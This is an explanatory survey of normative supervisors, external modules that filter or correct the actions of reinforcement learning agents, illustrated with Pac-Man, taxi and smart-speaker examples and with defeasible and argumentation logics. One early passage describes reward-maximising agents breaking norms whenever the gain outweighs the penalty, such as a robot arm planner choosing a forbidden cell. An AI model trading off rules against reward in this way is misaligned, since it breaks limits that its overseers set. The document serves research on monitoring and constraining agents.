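# Normative supervisors: checking and planning permitted actions for AI agents under partial observability

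## Norms, agents and supervisors

A normative supervisor is a module outside an AI agent that holds a set of norms, determines from the observed facts which of the agent's possible actions those norms permit, and restricts or corrects the agent's choice. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the module for reinforcement learning agents, which try out actions, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their behaviour to collect more of them. Most supervisors built since then monitor agents of this kind in small simulated worlds, such as a maze with ghosts or a grid with a taxi.

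### Why the norms sit outside the agent

An agent that maximises reward has no reason to respect a norm that its reward leaves out. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to reach point B and receives a positive reward there, −100 at obstacles and zero everywhere else. If the shortest route runs through somebody's bedroom, the agent will take it, because crossing a bedroom gives the same reward as crossing a corridor.

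A designer can write the missing norm into the reward as a penalty, but the agent will still violate the norm whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built one such agent for comparison. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid whose centre cell is off limits, and each predicted violation carries a penalty equivalent to losing 0.067 metres of progress, half the width of a cell. The planner therefore prefers a route through the centre if it brings the cube over 0.067 metres closer to its goal than a permitted route would. If rewards are bounded, a large enough penalty may prevent violations. If they are unbounded, as Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, there is no guarantee that the agent won't find a violation whose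 gain exceeds the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues also object that when an agent learns norms through training, nobody can tell from its behaviour why it complies or fails to, and that a small change in the norms means training again from scratch.

The researchers' own test case is the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet and 200 for each "scared" ghost it eats. A trained agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate about 1.7 of them per game over 100 games. The researchers then added a supervisor with a single "vegan" norm (do not eat ghosts), without retraining the agent. The agent ate no ghosts, and its win rate rose from 87% to 92%, though its average score fell from about 1,504 to 1,212 because it no longer earned points for ghosts. When they changed the norm to protect only the blue ghost, again without retraining, the agent went back to eating orange ghosts,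 about 0.8 per game, and almost never ate the blue one.

Waldner and colleagues also added a new rule at the third time step of a run, requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. Rules can be added this easily only if the supervisor intervenes while the agent is running. Alcaraz's system instead uses the supervisor's verdicts to train the agent. Its users can switch some existing norms on or off but cannot add a norm after training, because the agent has never learned what the new norm would require.

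### The vocabulary of norms

A regulative norm makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted, usually under a condition. In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, O(p | q) means "if q is the case, p is obligatory". *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the example of a duty to lock the door at night. A prohibition F(p) is the same as O(¬p), so a ban on speeding is an obligation not to speed. Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, P(p) = ¬O(¬p), so one may whistle in the street because no norm forbids it.

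Neufeld calls this last kind weak permission and distinguishes it from strong permission, which someone must state explicitly and which makes an exception to a prohibition. For example, drivers may not stop on the road, but a taxi may stop to let a passenger out. Under weak permission, an agent may do anything the norm base does not forbid, including actions that should have been forbidden but were overlooked.

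Constitutive norms, by contrast, specify that one thing counts as another in a given context. Alcaraz notes, for example, that taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the shop's manager. Supervisors depend heavily on these norms because an agent's sensors detect positions and objects, while its norms concern theft, danger or emergencies. In the Pac-Man supervisor, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within one cell of the square that Pac-Man would enter.

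Most everyday norms are defeasible, meaning they hold unless a stronger or more specific rule defeats them. The taxi's exception defeats the general ban on stopping, and further facts can defeat the exception, such as the taxi being off duty or a free parking space right beside it. Norms also conflict. Speeding is forbidden, but a parent with a dying child in the car ought to speed to the hospital, so one norm forbids what another requires. In other cases, the duties don't contradict each other, but circumstances make it impossible to fulfil both, as when someone has to be at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same hour. Neufeld uses the term "normative deadlock" for situations where every available action violates some norm.

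A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent violates another obligation. For example, a borrower ought to return a library book by Friday, and a borrower who fails to do so ought to pay the fine. Paying the fine makes up for the lateness, but meeting a contrary-to-duty obligation does not always make up for the violation. In the standard puzzle from the philosophical literature, one ought not to murder, but if one does murder, one ought to do it gently, and doing it gently does not make the murder acceptable. A supervisor has to handle both kinds of obligation, because agents sometimes commit violations and still need guidance when they do.

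The last distinction is between maintenance and achievement obligations. A duty to wear a helmet while cycling is a maintenance obligation. It applies at each moment of the ride, and a checker can test it at any moment by looking at the cyclist. A duty to go shopping because one's spouse has asked is an achievement obligation. It covers a stretch of time, and no single moment of not shopping violates it, so a checker has to remember the request and know the deadline. Neufeld treats only maintenance obligations. Such an obligation, written O(p | q), is violated at any step where q is true and p is not.

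Some duties that take time can be rewritten to fit this test. In *Normative Narrator* (2026), Neufeld and van Berkel oblige a taxi with a passenger on board to be at the destination, which is impossible at pick-up. They add a contrary-to-duty obligation to head towards the destination for as long as the taxi is not there. Each step can then be checked without any memory, but even a perfect journey violates the first obligation at every step until the taxi arrives.

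### The agent's world as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A labelled MDP has five parts:

- a set S of states;
- a function A that gives the actions A(s) available in state s;
- transition probabilities Pr(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
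- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such transition;
- a labelling function L, which attaches to a situation the plain statements that are true in it, such as "it is raining".

The labels let a reasoner apply the norms, since it can use a fact such as "it is raining" but not a bare state number. Some systems label only states. Neufeld and van Berkel label pairs of a state and an action, which suits a supervisor that has to judge an action before it happens. The definition here follows theirs.

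A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy chooses in each state the action with the highest value. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still learn these values by trial and error. In Q-learning, the method behind most of the systems discussed here, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

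Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and the learning rate α sets how much one new experience changes the old estimate. Neither formula refers to norms. A supervisor that filters actions removes some of the options without changing their values, and the agent picks the highest-valued action that remains.

Under partial observability, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state s, not s itself. For example, the robot arm of Waldner and colleagues has to locate the cube from a camera image. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) includes these observations in the model. The agent and supervisor then have to use a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states that changes with each action and observation.

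### Once round the loop

Neufeld and van Berkel's taxi example shows the whole cycle. The taxi drives through a small grid world in which rain can turn into a hurricane. A hurricane counts as an emergency, during which the taxi must be at a safe place or, failing that, head towards one. Suppose a hurricane has begun, the passenger's hotel is to the east and the shelter is to the west.

The agent observes its state and sends it to the supervisor with the list of available actions. For each action, a labeller records what would be true if the taxi took it, such as that there is a hurricane, a passenger is on board, and going west brings the taxi nearer to the shelter. A reasoner combines these facts with general knowledge about the grid and with the norm base, then uses defeasible logic to derive which obligations hold and which of them the action would violate. The filter counts the violations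 and passes on only the actions with the fewest. In an emergency, the taxi is explicitly permitted not to be at the destination, which overrides its duty to the passenger. Driving west therefore violates one norm, because the taxi is not yet at a safe place. Driving east violates two, because the taxi is also heading the wrong way.

If several actions remain, the policy picks the one with the highest action value. The taxi executes it, the world moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats.

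The Pac-Man supervisor saved a timestamped report of each violation, along with the state of the game. From these reports, Neufeld and colleagues found four places in the maze where the agent could be left with no compliant move. They added a norm that steered it away from those places, and the remaining violations disappeared in the next test of 100 games.

Supervision can make the agent much less useful. Over 100 episodes, the taxi delivered its passenger 98% of the time without the supervisor and 55% with it, mostly because the supervised taxi waited out emergencies at a safe point until the episode ended. Whether that is a failure depends on how much one values reaching the hotel over avoiding a drive through a hurricane. The supervised taxi never drove away from safety when it should have been heading there, while the unsupervised one did so about seven times per episode.

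### What "legitimate" means

Here, a legitimate action, or permitted action, is one that the norms permit after all exceptions have been applied and all conflicts settled. Alcaraz uses "legitimate" in this sense for actions that survive a formal debate between models of the people concerned, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police.

A supervisor takes its norm base as given, so legitimacy in this sense is separate from political legitimacy, which is about whether a government or other authority has the right to make rules and expect obedience. If somebody encodes an occupying army's curfew, the supervisor will classify going out after dark as illegitimate, whether or not the army has the right to impose the curfew.

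Not every action that passes the filter is legitimate. During the hurricane, every move the taxi can make before it reaches the shelter violates some norm, so the filter lets through the least bad one, which is still a violation.

### Four questions for any supervisor

How much a supervisor can achieve depends on the answers to four questions. One is which actions the norms permit once exceptions, conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations are taken into account. A list of banned actions is not enough to answer it.

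Supervisors also differ in when they check an act. A check beforehand can prevent a violation, but it relies on a prediction of what the act will do. Alcaraz considers it "very unrealistic" to work out in advance what is legitimate in a world that is uncertain, only partly visible and full of relevant factors. Alcaraz's supervisor instead judges the outcome, after any harm has been done.

How far ahead the supervisor looks also matters. Pac-Man can enter a corridor between two ghosts without breaking any norms, then find that every way out involves eating one of them. A supervisor that checks one move at a time will approve each step into the corridor.

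The supervisor's verdicts depend on the facts it has. In one of the Pac-Man violations, the agent ate a power pellet, which makes ghosts edible, and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not scared before that move, so the prohibition did not apply to any fact the supervisor had. In a simpler case, the robot arm's model predicts that the cube will come to rest in a legal cell, but the push sends it into the forbidden one. The supervisor may then reason flawlessly from a false fact and still reach the wrong verdict.

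## Deriving the permitted actions from rules

To settle exceptions and conflicts, a supervisor needs a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Standard deontic logic can't do this. It treats two conflicting obligations as a contradiction, and it doesn't let a permission make an exception to a ban. Neufeld also mentions that it allows Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Richer logics avoid these problems, but most take a lot of computation and few come with working software.

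Neufeld and colleagues chose defeasible deontic logic, which the theorem prover SPINdle can handle quickly enough to run at every step of a game. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting supervisor in more detail and tests it on batches of 1,000 games.

### Facts, rules and rankings

At every step, the supervisor builds a small "defeasible theory" with four parts: a set of facts, a set of regulative rules, a set of constitutive rules, and a superiority relation that says which rule wins when two of them clash. The facts are plain statements about the current state, such as where Pac-Man is. Each rule has a condition and a conclusion, and its arrow shows how strong it is:

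- A strict rule, A → B, has no exceptions. Whenever A holds, B holds.
- A defeasible rule, A ⇒ B, supports B unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- A defeater, A ⇝ B, can never establish B. It can only stop a defeasible rule from establishing the opposite of B.

A small O on the arrow marks a regulative rule, whose conclusion is an obligation, and a small C marks a constitutive rule. For example, the case of the parent with a dying child looks like this:

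- limit: ⇒O ¬speed
- hospital: dying_child ⇒O speed
- hospital > limit

The rule "limit" has no condition, so it applies on every drive, and normally the driver must not speed. Once "dying_child" is among the facts, both rules apply, and the ranking in the third line makes speeding obligatory. If the hospital rule were instead a defeater, dying_child ⇝O speed, it would only block the ban, and the driver would be free to speed but would have no duty to. This is how the logic expresses strong permissions. If "limit" were a strict rule, the defeater would have no effect and speeding would remain forbidden.

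### When an obligation holds

The notation +∂O p means that the theory defeasibly proves that p is obligatory. Facts and strict rules may be enough to establish this by themselves. If they aren't, Neufeld's definition sets three conditions:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for p applies, which means that the theory proves every part of its condition.
2. The facts and strict rules don't establish the opposite, ¬p.
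3. Every rule for ¬p fails, either because the theory refutes part of its condition or because a stronger rule for p applies.

The stronger rule in condition 3 can differ from the rule that satisfies condition 1. A proof therefore resembles a short debate, with an argument for p, the arguments against it, and replies to those arguments. Argumentation frameworks develop this idea much further.

If the prover's exhaustive search finds no proof that p is forbidden, p is weakly permitted. The same default applies when two rules block each other. Suppose the speeding example lacked the line that ranks its two rules. With a dying child in the car, each rule would block the other under condition 3, so the theory would prove neither obligation and the parent would be permitted to drive at any speed.

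### One prohibition, line by line

The "vegan" norm base contains one regulative norm, which bans eating ghosts. The supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and which of the five actions (North, South, East, West and Stop) are available. Constitutive norms link these facts to eating a ghost.

Suppose Pac-Man is at square (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5), two squares to the north. If Pac-Man moves north to (2,4), the ghost may step onto the same square, and Pac-Man will eat it. The relevant rules are:

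- vegan: ⇒O ¬eat
- range: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) →C north_range
- north: scared, north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North

The prohibition on moving north takes four lines to derive:

1. pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) and scared hold, because they are facts.
2. north_range holds, by the strict rule "range" and line 1.
3. O(¬eat) holds, by the rule "vegan". It has no condition to satisfy, and no rule in the theory supports a duty to eat.
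4. O(¬North) holds, by the rule "north" and lines 1 to 3. No rule supports a duty to move north, so nothing opposes this conclusion either.

If the ghost were not scared, the condition of "north" would fail and line 4 would disappear. Moving north would then be permitted, though it might get Pac-Man killed.

The ban is deliberately cautious. The supervisor treats any move that could end in eating a ghost as eating it, even though ghosts move at random and the one at (2,5) may well go elsewhere. At each step, the supervisor generates new rules like "range" only for the squares that matter. This keeps the theory small, rarely more than 50 rules in the vegan tests.

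Longer chains work the same way. In another of Neufeld's norm bases, Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. These norms produce the same ban on moving north, and anyone who inspects the derivation can trace the ban to the duty to be benevolent.

### From conclusions to permitted actions

Once SPINdle has returned its conclusions, the supervisor goes through the available actions A(s) and removes each one that the theory proves to be forbidden:

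permitted(s) = { a in A(s) : the theory does not prove O(¬a) }

The agent then uses its policy to choose among the remaining actions. Pac-Man can perform only one action at a time, so Neufeld adds rules by which a duty to perform one action excludes all the others.

This method needs only one run of the prover per step when a compliant action exists, but it detects a violation only if the theory forbids a specific action by name. Bans pass down easily from abstract acts to concrete ones. If moving north counts as eating a ghost, a ban on eating ghosts also forbids moving north. Duties are harder to pass down. Suppose an agent has a duty to negotiate, and both paying and surrendering its goods would count as negotiating. A rule that passed the duty down would make both actions obligatory, although either would fulfil the duty. Since the agent can only do one at a time, each obligation would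 also forbid the other action, and the theory would contradict itself.

Neufeld's alternative tests each action separately. The supervisor adds "the agent does a" to the facts, derives everything that follows, and looks for an obligation O(p) where p does not follow. If it finds one, action a violates a norm. Paying and surrendering the goods both pass this test because "negotiate" follows from either.

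Neufeld tried this method on a merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack, it must negotiate, and handing over its goods counts as negotiating. The only way out of the merchant's home area runs through a dangerous place. The merchant went through it and surrendered its goods when attacked. Later, it took a safe detour instead of crossing a second dangerous area. This flexibility requires running the prover once for every action.

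### When every action violates a norm

Sometimes the filter removes every action. The supervisor then looks for a "lesser evil" by giving each action a score. For an action a, it adds O(a) to the facts, as if a were obligatory, and runs the prover again. A fact beats any defeasible rule that contradicts it, so SPINdle's log lists the norms that forbid a as defeated, while the norms that a complies with remain applied. The score is

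score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor passes the highest-scoring action to the agent. If several actions tie, it passes them all and the agent's policy chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher of the Mīmāṃsā school, who wanted to resolve conflicts among the commands of the Vedas by preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

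In one violation report from the vegan tests, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was just around the corner to the northwest. Going east, going west and standing still could each end in eating a ghost, so all three actions received the same score. Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still (eat ⇒O Stop). Going east or west now violated two norms and standing still violated only one, so the supervisor recommended only Stop. This is a small version of the "gentle murder" puzzle, and Stop is the intended answer. Eating the ghost still counts as a violation, and the supervisor files a report.

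### Norms of unequal gravity

The score gives every norm the same weight. For example, suppose a delivery robot can no longer stop in time. It can hit a pedestrian, which violates the norm against injuring people, or swerve through a flower bed onto a cycle path, which violates one norm against damaging property and another against using cycle paths. Other things being equal, the robot will hit the pedestrian because that violates fewer norms.

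The result also depends on how the author divides up the norms, even when the accident is the same. If the norm base had a single rule against leaving the pavement instead of the two rules about flower beds and cycle paths, the options would tie. If it had separate rules against endangering, striking and injuring people, the robot would swerve.

Norms that the agent obeys can also distort the score. If every action triggers the same n rules, an action that defeats d of them scores (n − d) − d = n − 2d, so the action with the fewest violations scores highest. But actions can trigger different rules. For example, an action that violates two norms and complies with four scores 2, while another that violates one and complies with one scores 0, so the supervisor recommends the action with more violations. Neufeld acknowledges that one can't prove in general that this score finds the action with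 the fewest violations, because that depends on how the rules are written. Neufeld does prove it for the method that tests each action separately, which counts only unfulfilled obligations.

An author who cares more about one norm can write it twice. Neufeld tested this with an "unfair vegan" Pac-Man, which was forbidden to eat either ghost, with the ban on eating the blue one written twice. Over 1,000 games it ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 blue and 20 orange under the ordinary vegan norm. Both times it ate the blue ghost, it was trapped in a corner and could not eat the orange one instead.

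Duplication works well enough for two ghosts but is hard to maintain in a larger norm base. For a ban on injuring people to outweigh any combination of ten minor norms, the norm base needs at least eleven copies of the ban, plus another for each minor norm added later. Somebody also has to express a moral judgement as a number of copies, either by deciding how many traffic violations are as bad as one injury or by ensuring that no number of violations can ever equal one.

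### The Pac-Man tests

The tests used a maze of 20 by 11 squares with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Pac-Man loses a point for every move and gains 500 for winning. The highest possible score is usually 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for 250 games each. The "safe" agent learned to avoid all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, and the "hungry" agent learned to hunt the scared ones. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

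| Norm base | Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegetarian (blue ghosts protected) | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
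| Vegetarian, avoiding danger spots | Hungry | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Vegan, avoiding power pellets | Hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, avoiding whole regions | Hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly affected how often it won. The researchers had reported perfect compliance in 2021 after 100 games, but compliance was not perfect in the longer test.

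According to the supervisor's log, Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side in nearly every failure. The only other situation, a dead end with a ghost at its entrance, occurred once in 2,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these are the only situations in this maze where Pac-Man has no compliant move, because two ghosts cannot block every direction when three or more are open.

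For comparison, an agent that other researchers had trained to obey the same norm ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,268.5 points over 100 games, roughly the same as the supervised agents. On these numbers, supervision is no better than training at preventing violations. Its advantages are that the norms can change without retraining and that it records every violation it detects.

The log contained no report of the blue ghost that Pac-Man ate together with a power pellet, which happened in an early vegetarian test of 100 games. The norm that the researchers then added, against entering danger spots when a ghost is near, looks like this for a move north:

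- avoid: ⇒O ¬enter_danger
- north_danger: danger_in_north_range, ghost_near_danger, O(¬enter_danger) ⇒O ¬North

In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts but won 87 games instead of 94. A drop from one ghost to none is weak evidence that the norm worked. A longer test with better-trained agents didn't strengthen it, because Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games with or without the extra norm. The researchers suspect that more training had taught the agent to stay out of the dead end, since there is no food there.

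Norms can also prevent violations but harm the agent's performance far too much. If Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, the ghosts never become scared and Pac-Man can never eat a ghost. Forbidding the squares with power pellets therefore produced perfect compliance, but the agent won only 13.9% of its games. This was partly because the forbidden squares created new dead ends, and partly because the policy had learned to play without this norm and still favoured moves the supervisor now blocked. Its next choice was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost ate it. Forbidding whole regions around the power pellets put some of the food out of reach, which made the game unwinnable.

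How much the rules hurt performance also depends on the environment. In a miniature maze with one ghost, Neufeld's vegan Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 442 to 25. Neufeld thinks this is because a small maze has few safe places, so losing an option is more often fatal.

Two other norm bases tested exceptions that depend on what the agent has already done. Under the "all-or-nothing" rule, Pac-Man had to avoid eating ghosts, but once it ate one, a defeater lifted the ban for the rest of the game. It violated the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Under a milder version, eating a ghost lifted the ban only for ghosts of that colour, and Pac-Man committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. Both permissions worked as written. The researchers believe the extra points from permitted ghosts drew the agent into more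 situations where eating one was unavoidable. That may be right, but the plain vegan agent ate 43 ghosts, only 12 to 14 fewer than the violations here, and with counts this low the difference could easily be chance.

Neufeld also tested a direct conflict between rules. A new rule obliged Pac-Man to eat the orange ghost whenever it was in range, and the superiority relation placed this duty above the ban. Neufeld counts the test as a success, but the figures are inconsistent. Pac-Man reportedly ate 0.034 orange ghosts per game, far fewer than the 0.79 it ate in the earlier test, when it merely had permission, yet the average scores are almost identical. A misprint in the ghost count would explain this, but the results as reported don't show that Pac-Man fulfilled the duty.

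### The normative narrator

Neufeld and van Berkel rebuilt the supervisor in 2026 with a different reasoning engine and made it able to explain its verdicts. They call the new version a normative narrator. It uses answer set programming, in which the user writes a problem as a set of rules and a solver computes which statements the rules jointly support. The rules can refer to missing information, as in "if there is no sign of a flood risk, being at home counts as being safe". A solver called deolingo adds obligations and prohibitions to this language.

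The rules express exceptions as default obligations, which hold unless the program derives a permission to do otherwise. For example, the taxi must be at its passenger's destination unless there is an emergency.

For every available action a, the solver computes an answer set, which contains all the facts and obligations that would hold if the taxi took that action. The filter, which lets through the actions with the fewest violations, counts them as follows:

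Viol(a) = number of statements p where O(p) holds but p does not + number of statements p where both F(p) and p hold

If a compliant action exists, the lowest count is zero, so the same step covers both ordinary situations and those where every action violates a norm. Compliance with other norms earns no credit, which removes one of the distortions in the Pac-Man score. But the formula counts distinct statements, so an author can't give a norm more weight by duplicating it.

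Neufeld and van Berkel use ranked values instead. Each norm promotes a value. The duty to reach a safe place promotes Safety, and the duty to reach the destination promotes Duty. When several actions tie for the lowest violation count and each violates at least one norm, the narrator can compare the values involved and reject the actions that go against the most important one.

To show this, the researchers removed the permission that normally suspends the destination duty in an emergency. A hurricane is under way, the passenger asks for the hotel in the east, and the shelter is in the west. Driving in either direction now violates three obligations. Both directions violate the obligations to be at a safe place and to be at the destination. Driving west also violates the obligation to head for the destination, while driving east violates the obligation to head for safety. Since Safety ranks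 above Duty, the narrator chooses west.

Values only break ties, however, so the filter still counts serious and minor violations equally. Suppose the taxi also had a duty to follow its passenger's directions. Driving west would then violate four obligations, while driving east would violate three. The filter would discard west before comparing any values, so the taxi would drive east into the storm even though Safety ranks above Duty.

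### Explaining a choice to the passenger

The passenger who wanted to go east may ask why the taxi went west. The narrator then gives a contrastive answer, which gives reasons for the chosen action and explains why the reasons for the alternatives were not enough.

The explanation begins with the data for each action. These include observed facts (going west brings the taxi closer to the shelter), facts that follow from constitutive norms (there is an emergency), the obligations in force and the number of violations. A trace then shows how each obligation arose. There is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency, so the taxi must be at a safe place. It isn't, so it must head towards one, and going west does that. The taxi also has a passenger and is not at the destination, so it must head there, which going west doesn't do. Finally, the explanation compares the actions by the values they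 serve. Going east or north serves Duty but goes against Safety, which has priority, and going west does the opposite.

The trace comes from the same rules that the filter used, so it is more than a plausible story made up afterwards. But its wording comes from notes that the norm base's writer attaches to each rule, and a careless note will produce a misleading explanation. Neufeld and van Berkel illustrate the method with this one journey and do not report testing whether passengers understand the explanation. The trace also covers only the supervisor's part in the decision, not how the agent uses its learned values to choose among the actions that pass the filter.

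### Why the taxi broke one norm more often

In the taxi study, Neufeld and van Berkel trained an agent for 2 million steps, then recorded 100 episodes with the narrator and 100 without it. This time the permission to be away from the destination in an emergency was in force. The table gives the share of passengers delivered and the average number of violations per episode.

| | Without narrator | With narrator |
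|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading for safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

The narrator eliminated the violations that the taxi could avoid by steering correctly. Total violations across all four norms fell from about 20 per episode to about 14. Deliveries dropped because of the long waits at safe points.

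It is less obvious why violations of the duty to be at the destination more than doubled. Neufeld and van Berkel don't discuss this, but their norms suggest an explanation. The taxi violates this duty at every step when it carries a passenger, has not yet arrived and is not in an emergency. The supervised taxi never violated the accompanying duty to head for the destination, so it was driving the right way in ordinary weather during all 6.24 steps per episode that violated the duty to be there.

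The unsupervised taxi probably did much of its driving during hurricanes, when the duty to be at the destination is suspended, so those steps added no violations to its count. The supervised taxi went to the shelter instead. If the hurricane passed in time, it still had to drive to the hotel, possibly farther because of the detour, and every step of that journey counted as a violation. On this reading, the supervised taxi's count is higher because it drove more in normal weather, not because it was more disobedient.

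## Settling conflicts between norms by argumentation

The supervisors described so far use a single norm base, whose author decides in advance which rule defeats which. Deciding these priorities is harder when the norms come from several parties. A household, a manufacturer and a legislator may all have views on what a smart speaker should do, with each writing its own rules separately. Formal argumentation can combine such views. It treats each reason for or against an action as an argument and determines which arguments can be defended against objections.

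### Arguments, attacks and extensions

Most of this work builds on the abstract argumentation framework, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation, the set of pairs (x, y) where x attacks y. The content of the arguments does not affect the calculation of which ones are accepted.

Suppose a care robot is standing outside an occupied room. There are three arguments:

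- ban: do not enter an occupied room.
- rescue: an alarm is sounding, so enter to help.
- test: the alarm is a test.

"Rescue" attacks "ban", and "test" attacks "rescue". To decide which arguments to accept, Dung's theory looks for sets that can stand together:

- A set is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
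- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A set is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.

To find the grounded extension by hand, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks:

1. Nothing attacks "test", so accept it.
2. "Test" attacks "rescue", so reject "rescue".
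3. The only attacker of "ban" was "rescue", so accept "ban".

The grounded extension is {test, ban}, and the prohibition applies. Without "test", nothing attacks "rescue", so the grounded extension becomes {rescue} and the prohibition no longer applies.

"Rescue" attacks "ban" and not the other way round because somebody decided that emergencies are an exception to the ban. If the two attacked each other and there were no "test", both would have an attacker, so the grounded extension would be empty and both arguments would be undecided. The preferred extensions, which are the maximal complete ones, would be {ban} and {rescue}. Preferred extensions can thus accept arguments that the grounded extension leaves undecided, but there may be several that conflict, whereas the grounded extension is always unique.

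### The Jiminy adviser

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes an adviser that uses argumentation to combine the norms of several stakeholders. Each stakeholder supplies a normative system in advance, made up of regulative norms, constitutive norms and explicit permissions. If the facts match the condition of any norm, the adviser builds arguments from the norms and tells the agent which obligations to follow.

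An argument is a chain of norms that starts from observed facts. Arguments attack each other when their conclusions conflict. Observed facts defeat any conclusion that contradicts them, and permissions defeat obligations because permissions express exceptions. Constitutive norms take priority over regulative ones, because otherwise a company's duty to register could count as evidence that it had registered.

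The example that Liao and colleagues work through is a smart speaker that records what people say at home and picks up signs of a serious danger to society. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders have these norms:

- The law requires the speaker to comply with the law, and any company doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
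- The household wants devices that collect data to protect its privacy, but also wants them to report serious dangers to the authorities.
- The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a danger. It also holds that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The adviser merges these views in up to four steps and can stop as soon as no conflicting obligations remain.

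| Step | What the adviser combines | Obligations that survive together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: each stakeholder's arguments stay separate | Law: comply with the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| 2 | All the stakeholders' arguments | Either collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | All the stakeholders' norms | Either comply with the law and the GDPR and report; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
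| 4 | All the norms, plus a ranking of stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the danger |

At step 2, one stakeholder's arguments can attack another's, but each argument still uses only one stakeholder's norms. Step 3 allows arguments that combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires the company to comply with the GDPR. Here the new argument makes matters worse, because the adviser now has three options instead of two.

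In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the law's GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy. This permission also depends on the manufacturer's norm, so it first appears at step 3, where it defeats the arguments for protecting privacy and for collecting data. The speaker should then comply with the law and report the danger, and the adviser doesn't need to rank anyone.

In the original case it does need a ranking, which comes from the adviser's own rules. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. It also outranks the household when there is a danger; otherwise the household outranks the law. With this ranking, the law's argument defeats the household's demand for privacy. Nothing else attacked the duty to report dangers, which is the household's own norm, so that duty prevails.

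Liao and colleagues take the ranking rules as given, so someone still has to write them. The result also depends on less visible choices, such as the stakeholders' shared list of conflicting conclusions. In that list, collecting data without permission attacks compliance with the law but not vice versa, so "comply with the law" is missing from both options at step 2. A stakeholder who accepted the ranking might still object to the list.

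Sometimes the ranking leaves a conflict unresolved. The adviser can then leave the agent free to choose, or pass on the obligations from as many extensions as it can combine without conflict. Liao and colleagues don't choose between these options, because they think the right one depends on the agent and the situation.

They use preferred extensions in the example and warn that grounded ones easily lead to empty recommendations. In step 2, for example, the arguments for privacy and for collecting data attack each other, so the grounded extension contains no obligations. The adviser checks for conflicts among accepted obligations and would find none, so it would stop with an empty recommendation even though the stakeholders still disagreed.

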